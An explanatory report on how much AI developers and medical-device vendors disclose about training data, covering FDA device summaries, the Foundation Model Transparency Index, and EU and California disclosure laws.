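The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary for each device it authorises. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, a record number. Only 26 of the summaries (15.5%) reported patients' race or ethnicity. Fewer than one in five gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, the shares of sick and healthy patients that the device classifies correctly.

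That is still better than before. An earlier survey of 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023, cited in *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, found that 3.6% of summaries reported race or ethnicity, 0.9% reported anything about patients' socioeconomic status, and 77.9% gave no demographic information. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* puts the share with no demographic information at 95.5%. The two surveys may have covered different devices or counted different things as demographic information. Small differences between such surveys are therefore not good evidence of a trend, but a rise from 3.6% to 15.5% is harder to explain that way.

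These figures are weaker evidence about training data than they appear. The 95.5%, for example, concerns the patients on whom companies tested their devices. A summary that listed the age, sex and race of every test patient would count as transparent in a survey, even if the vendor had never described the patients whose data trained the device.

Even for test patients, vendors and researchers report who took part far more often than how well the product worked for each group. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, a review of radiology products, found 545 validation studies. Researchers gave the number of patients by age, sex or race in 392 of them (72%), but they also gave the product's performance for those groups in only 77 (14%). In most of the other 315 studies, they presumably could have calculated this, since they had already counted the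 patients, although some groups may have been too small for a useful result.

### General-purpose models

The broadest survey of the companies behind large models is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. "Foundation model" is their term for a general-purpose model that others build on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from electricity use to whistleblower protection. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The average score was 41 out of 100.

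Twenty of the indicators concern training data. Twelve cover how the company acquired the data, including its largest sources of public, licensed, user and synthetic data. Three cover how the company processed it. The last five cover the dataset's size, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, whether any outsider has direct access to it, and whether the description is detailed enough for someone else to rebuild it.

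| Company | How it acquired the data | What the data consists of |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 15% |

The five indicators in the last column had the lowest average score of any major topic in the index. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned one point on them, for disclosing the size of their data. So at most two of the 13 companies, IBM and Writer, gave an acceptable breakdown by language. AI21 Labs satisfied 11 of the 12 indicators on where its data came from but none on what it contained.

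None of the 20 indicators requires a breakdown by age, sex or ethnicity of the people who wrote the data or the people it describes. The closest indicator covers the pay, location and labour protections of workers who produce new data for the company. A company could score 100 without disclosing whether its medical text was mostly about men. The indicators omit these breakdowns partly because the figures rarely exist for text from the web, where nobody has recorded the writers' age or sex.

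The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025, but the fall exaggerates how much less companies disclosed. The researchers made the test harder in 2025, when 55 of the indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. Fourteen companies wrote their own reports for the 2024 edition, but only seven did in 2025, and the researchers had to search for public information on the other six. Reports written by the researchers scored about half as high as those written by companies, partly because companies could include information they had never published.

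Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, but in 2025 it disclosed nothing about the size of its data. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower the second time, with Meta falling from 60 to 31. IBM rose from 64 to 95. According to Tech Policy Press' *Looking Beyond the Black Box*, no company scored any points for transparency about data licensing in 2023, and only IBM named its licensed sources in 2025.

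### Objections to the index

Ten of the 23 companies the researchers contacted for the 2025 edition did not take part and received no score. Two never replied. Of those that declined, one said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses, and a third said its staff were too busy. The second reason is odd, because the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. The third is more serious, because a score depends partly on effort. After companies saw their first scores, they clarified or updated an average of 19 answers, and the average score rose by about ten points.

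EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published the most detailed criticism of the index in October 2023. The writers had an interest in the result because they had links to BLOOM-Z, an open model that the index had scored. They argued that the index measured how well a company had documented a commercial product, and that it could raise its score by hiring people to write documents of little value. They calculated that releasing the training data and the model's weights earned only 3 of the 100 points, although researchers can verify very little without them. They also found errors, such as BLOOM-Z being marked as not sharing details of its data when its model card linked directly to them.

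Wan and colleagues have since replaced or tightened most of the indicators. For example, an evaluation now counts as repeatable only if the company publishes its code and prompts. The objection about weighting still has some force, because open weights, training code, access to the data and a description good enough to rebuild the data are worth one point each. The scores for those indicators are therefore a better guide to what a company discloses about training data than the total.

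### Three kinds of silence

When a survey finds that a vendor hasn't disclosed the ages of its patients, the vendor may never have known them or may prefer not to publish them. A vendor can also get credit for publishing a statement that nobody can verify.

In *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness*, Fehr, Jaramillo-Gutierrez and colleagues (2022) piloted the European survey's method with three vendors, questioning them first in writing and then in a call.

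| State | What the vendor reported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Not measured | A company in India had trained its model on a public set of X-rays with no demographic information, so it couldn't compare groups | 0 |
| Measured but not published | A company in Germany said it couldn't disclose where or when its training data was collected, for business reasons | 0 |
| Published but not verifiable | The same German company said it had compared groups and found no differences, but couldn't give details | 0.5 |

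The Indian company disclosed everything it knew, including its source code, but got the same score on this point as a company that kept its answer secret. The pilot's researchers chose this scoring rule deliberately and called it conservative. The rule suits buyers, who learn nothing about the patients in either case, but it is misleading as a measure of secrecy.

Other surveys score disclosure differently. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, which covers products approved in Japan, records each item only as present or absent, so it can't separate the first two states. In some cases, Wan and colleagues' index gives a developer the point for explaining that it doesn't have the information and naming the company that does. The same answer could score zero in the pilot.

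Each of these situations needs a different remedy. Of the 168 FDA summaries from 2024, 142 didn't report race or ethnicity. If the vendors behind 100 of those had never recorded it, a law requiring vendors to publish what they know would raise the number of summaries with this information from 26 to 68 at most. For the other 100, hospitals would have to start recording race, or vendors would have to buy different data. Neither change would help a reader decide whether to believe the German company, which would have to show its results to an independent party.

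A better survey would ask vendors whether they measured each item, whether they published it, and whether anyone outside the company has checked it. Usually only the vendor can say whether it measured an item, so a survey of public documents alone isn't enough.

### "Sufficiently representative"

The EU's AI Act is the only one of the three laws discussed here that requires representative training data. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, quotes the main rule, under which datasets for training, validation and testing must be relevant and "sufficiently representative". They must contain no errors and be complete enough for the system's purpose, but only "to the best extent possible". The datasets must also have appropriate statistical properties, including for the groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used. According to the Act's preamble,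 reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, these requirements also apply to labels. Rotterdam's data could have failed on both representativeness and labels, since it included very few young people and its labels didn't separate fraud from honest mistakes.

The summary at the top of the European Commission's *Article 10* page leaves out the law's qualifications, so its requirement that datasets be "relevant, representative, and free of errors" is stricter than the law. No large dataset is free of errors. The law's word "sufficiently" also leaves room for a company to argue about how much is enough, and the article sets no number or test.

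Article 10 doesn't apply yet, and it will cover only "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026), an amending law, postponed it. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. So no court can yet have ruled on whether a company broke Article 10.

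One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. That October, they adopted exceptional measures to finish by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

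The unfinished work includes the standard on datasets, prEN 18284. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from Germany's standards body, describes it as defining "metrics and methodology" for qualities such as representativeness. It will largely determine what Article 10 means in practice. If it requires a comparison with a named reference population, auditors will have something definite to check. But if it only requires a company to choose a suitable measure and record its reasons, the company could pick one on which its data does well.

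Article 10 of the EU AI Act governs the data used to develop high-risk AI systems. A company has to describe its datasets in technical documentation, for which the Act suggests datasheets. It shows this documentation to authorities but doesn't have to publish it, so the public may see little of it. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring, the company will also judge for itself whether it complies. An outside certifier will check many of the medical devices that use AI.

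### Laws that require publication

A separate part of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. Developers give the size of the data within very broad ranges and describe the languages it covers. They name large public datasets, state whether they used licensed material, customers' data or synthetic data, and list the top 10% of the websites they scraped, ranked by the amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer. The requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, but developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market.

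The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026. It checks whether a developer has provided an adequate summary, but isn't expected to go through the training data work by work. Wan and colleagues finished their scoring before that date and expect the summaries to raise scores in later editions. They designed their 2025 indicators to match the template, so this prediction will be easy to test.

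California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, so it doesn't apply to a program that only scores X-rays or job applicants. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, the types of data, and when the data was collected. It must also state whether the data includes copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data.

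| | Article 10 | EU public summary | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models | Generative AI |
| Applies from | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| Composition by group | The data must suit the groups concerned, but the company needn't publish figures | Languages, but no counts of people | Not required |
| Sources | In documents for authorities | Yes, in public | Yes, in public |
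| Who checks | The company, or an outside certifier for some products; then national authorities | The EU's AI Office | Nobody named in the law |

AB 2013 doesn't set a penalty or name an enforcer, although the state's attorney general could presumably sue a company under general consumer law. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in December 2025 to have the law struck down. It argued that the law would destroy the value of its trade secrets and force it to speak against its will. In March 2026 a federal judge found that xAI had described those secrets only in general terms, and refused to suspend the law while the case continued. This wasn't a final ruling on whether the law is valid.

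The ruling also doesn't settle how much detail is enough. A developer could write that its data came from "publicly available web pages and licensed material" and argue that this is a high-level summary of its sources. If a court agreed, the law would add very little to what companies already disclose.

### What companies stand to lose

Companies' most common reason for withholding information is competition. For 27 of the index's 100 indicators, Anthropic told the researchers that the information was proprietary. Google argued that a competitor could work out much of how it had built a model by combining a figure for computing power with the model's size, its design and a summary of its data. It also warned that details of training data could help attackers "poison" the data by planting harmful material where Google would collect it.

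These worries are reasonable when they concern the exact mix of text and how it was filtered, which are expensive to discover. They are much weaker reasons to withhold the number of patients over 65 in a set of X-rays, since a hospital with many elderly patients needs that number and a competitor can't build a product from it. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything in the index and stay in business. But IBM sells to companies that ask for such assurances and advertises its models as trustworthy, so it has more to gain from openness than a company that sells chatbots to the public.

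Copyright gives companies a stronger reason to withhold details of their training data than they usually admit. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had copied from pirate libraries. A company that names its sources may give future plaintiffs evidence, and Wan and colleagues think such lawsuits discourage openness about training data. For authors, that evidence is a reason to require disclosure, since they can't enforce their rights without knowing who used their work.

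Developers can describe the people in a dataset without naming the works in it. A vendor could, for example, publish the share of its medical records that came from women or the share of its text in Kiswahili. The two laws that require publication ask mainly for sources, which are the riskiest details for companies to disclose. Disclosing sources helps publishers and authors but does little for a patient who wants to know whether a product learned from people like her.

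Privacy can limit how detailed the breakdown should be, since figures for a very small group can identify someone. Vendors can merge small groups or report them as "fewer than 10", which still shows that the group is nearly absent. Privacy law has also discouraged some companies from recording traits such as ethnicity. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the amendments of July 2026 extend the legal basis for using sensitive data in the EU when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. More vendors may therefore measure their data, but the amendments don't require anyone to publish the results.

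For a medical or hiring product, a sensible minimum disclosure would be the number of people in each main group, the number whose group is unknown, and where and when the vendor collected the data. Vendors could give supplier names and individual records to a regulator or an auditor in confidence. Fehr and colleagues want the law to require public documentation of medical AI, including its training data, and suggest putting it in EUDAMED so that vendors fill in only one form. When they searched the database in 2023, it had no field for training data.
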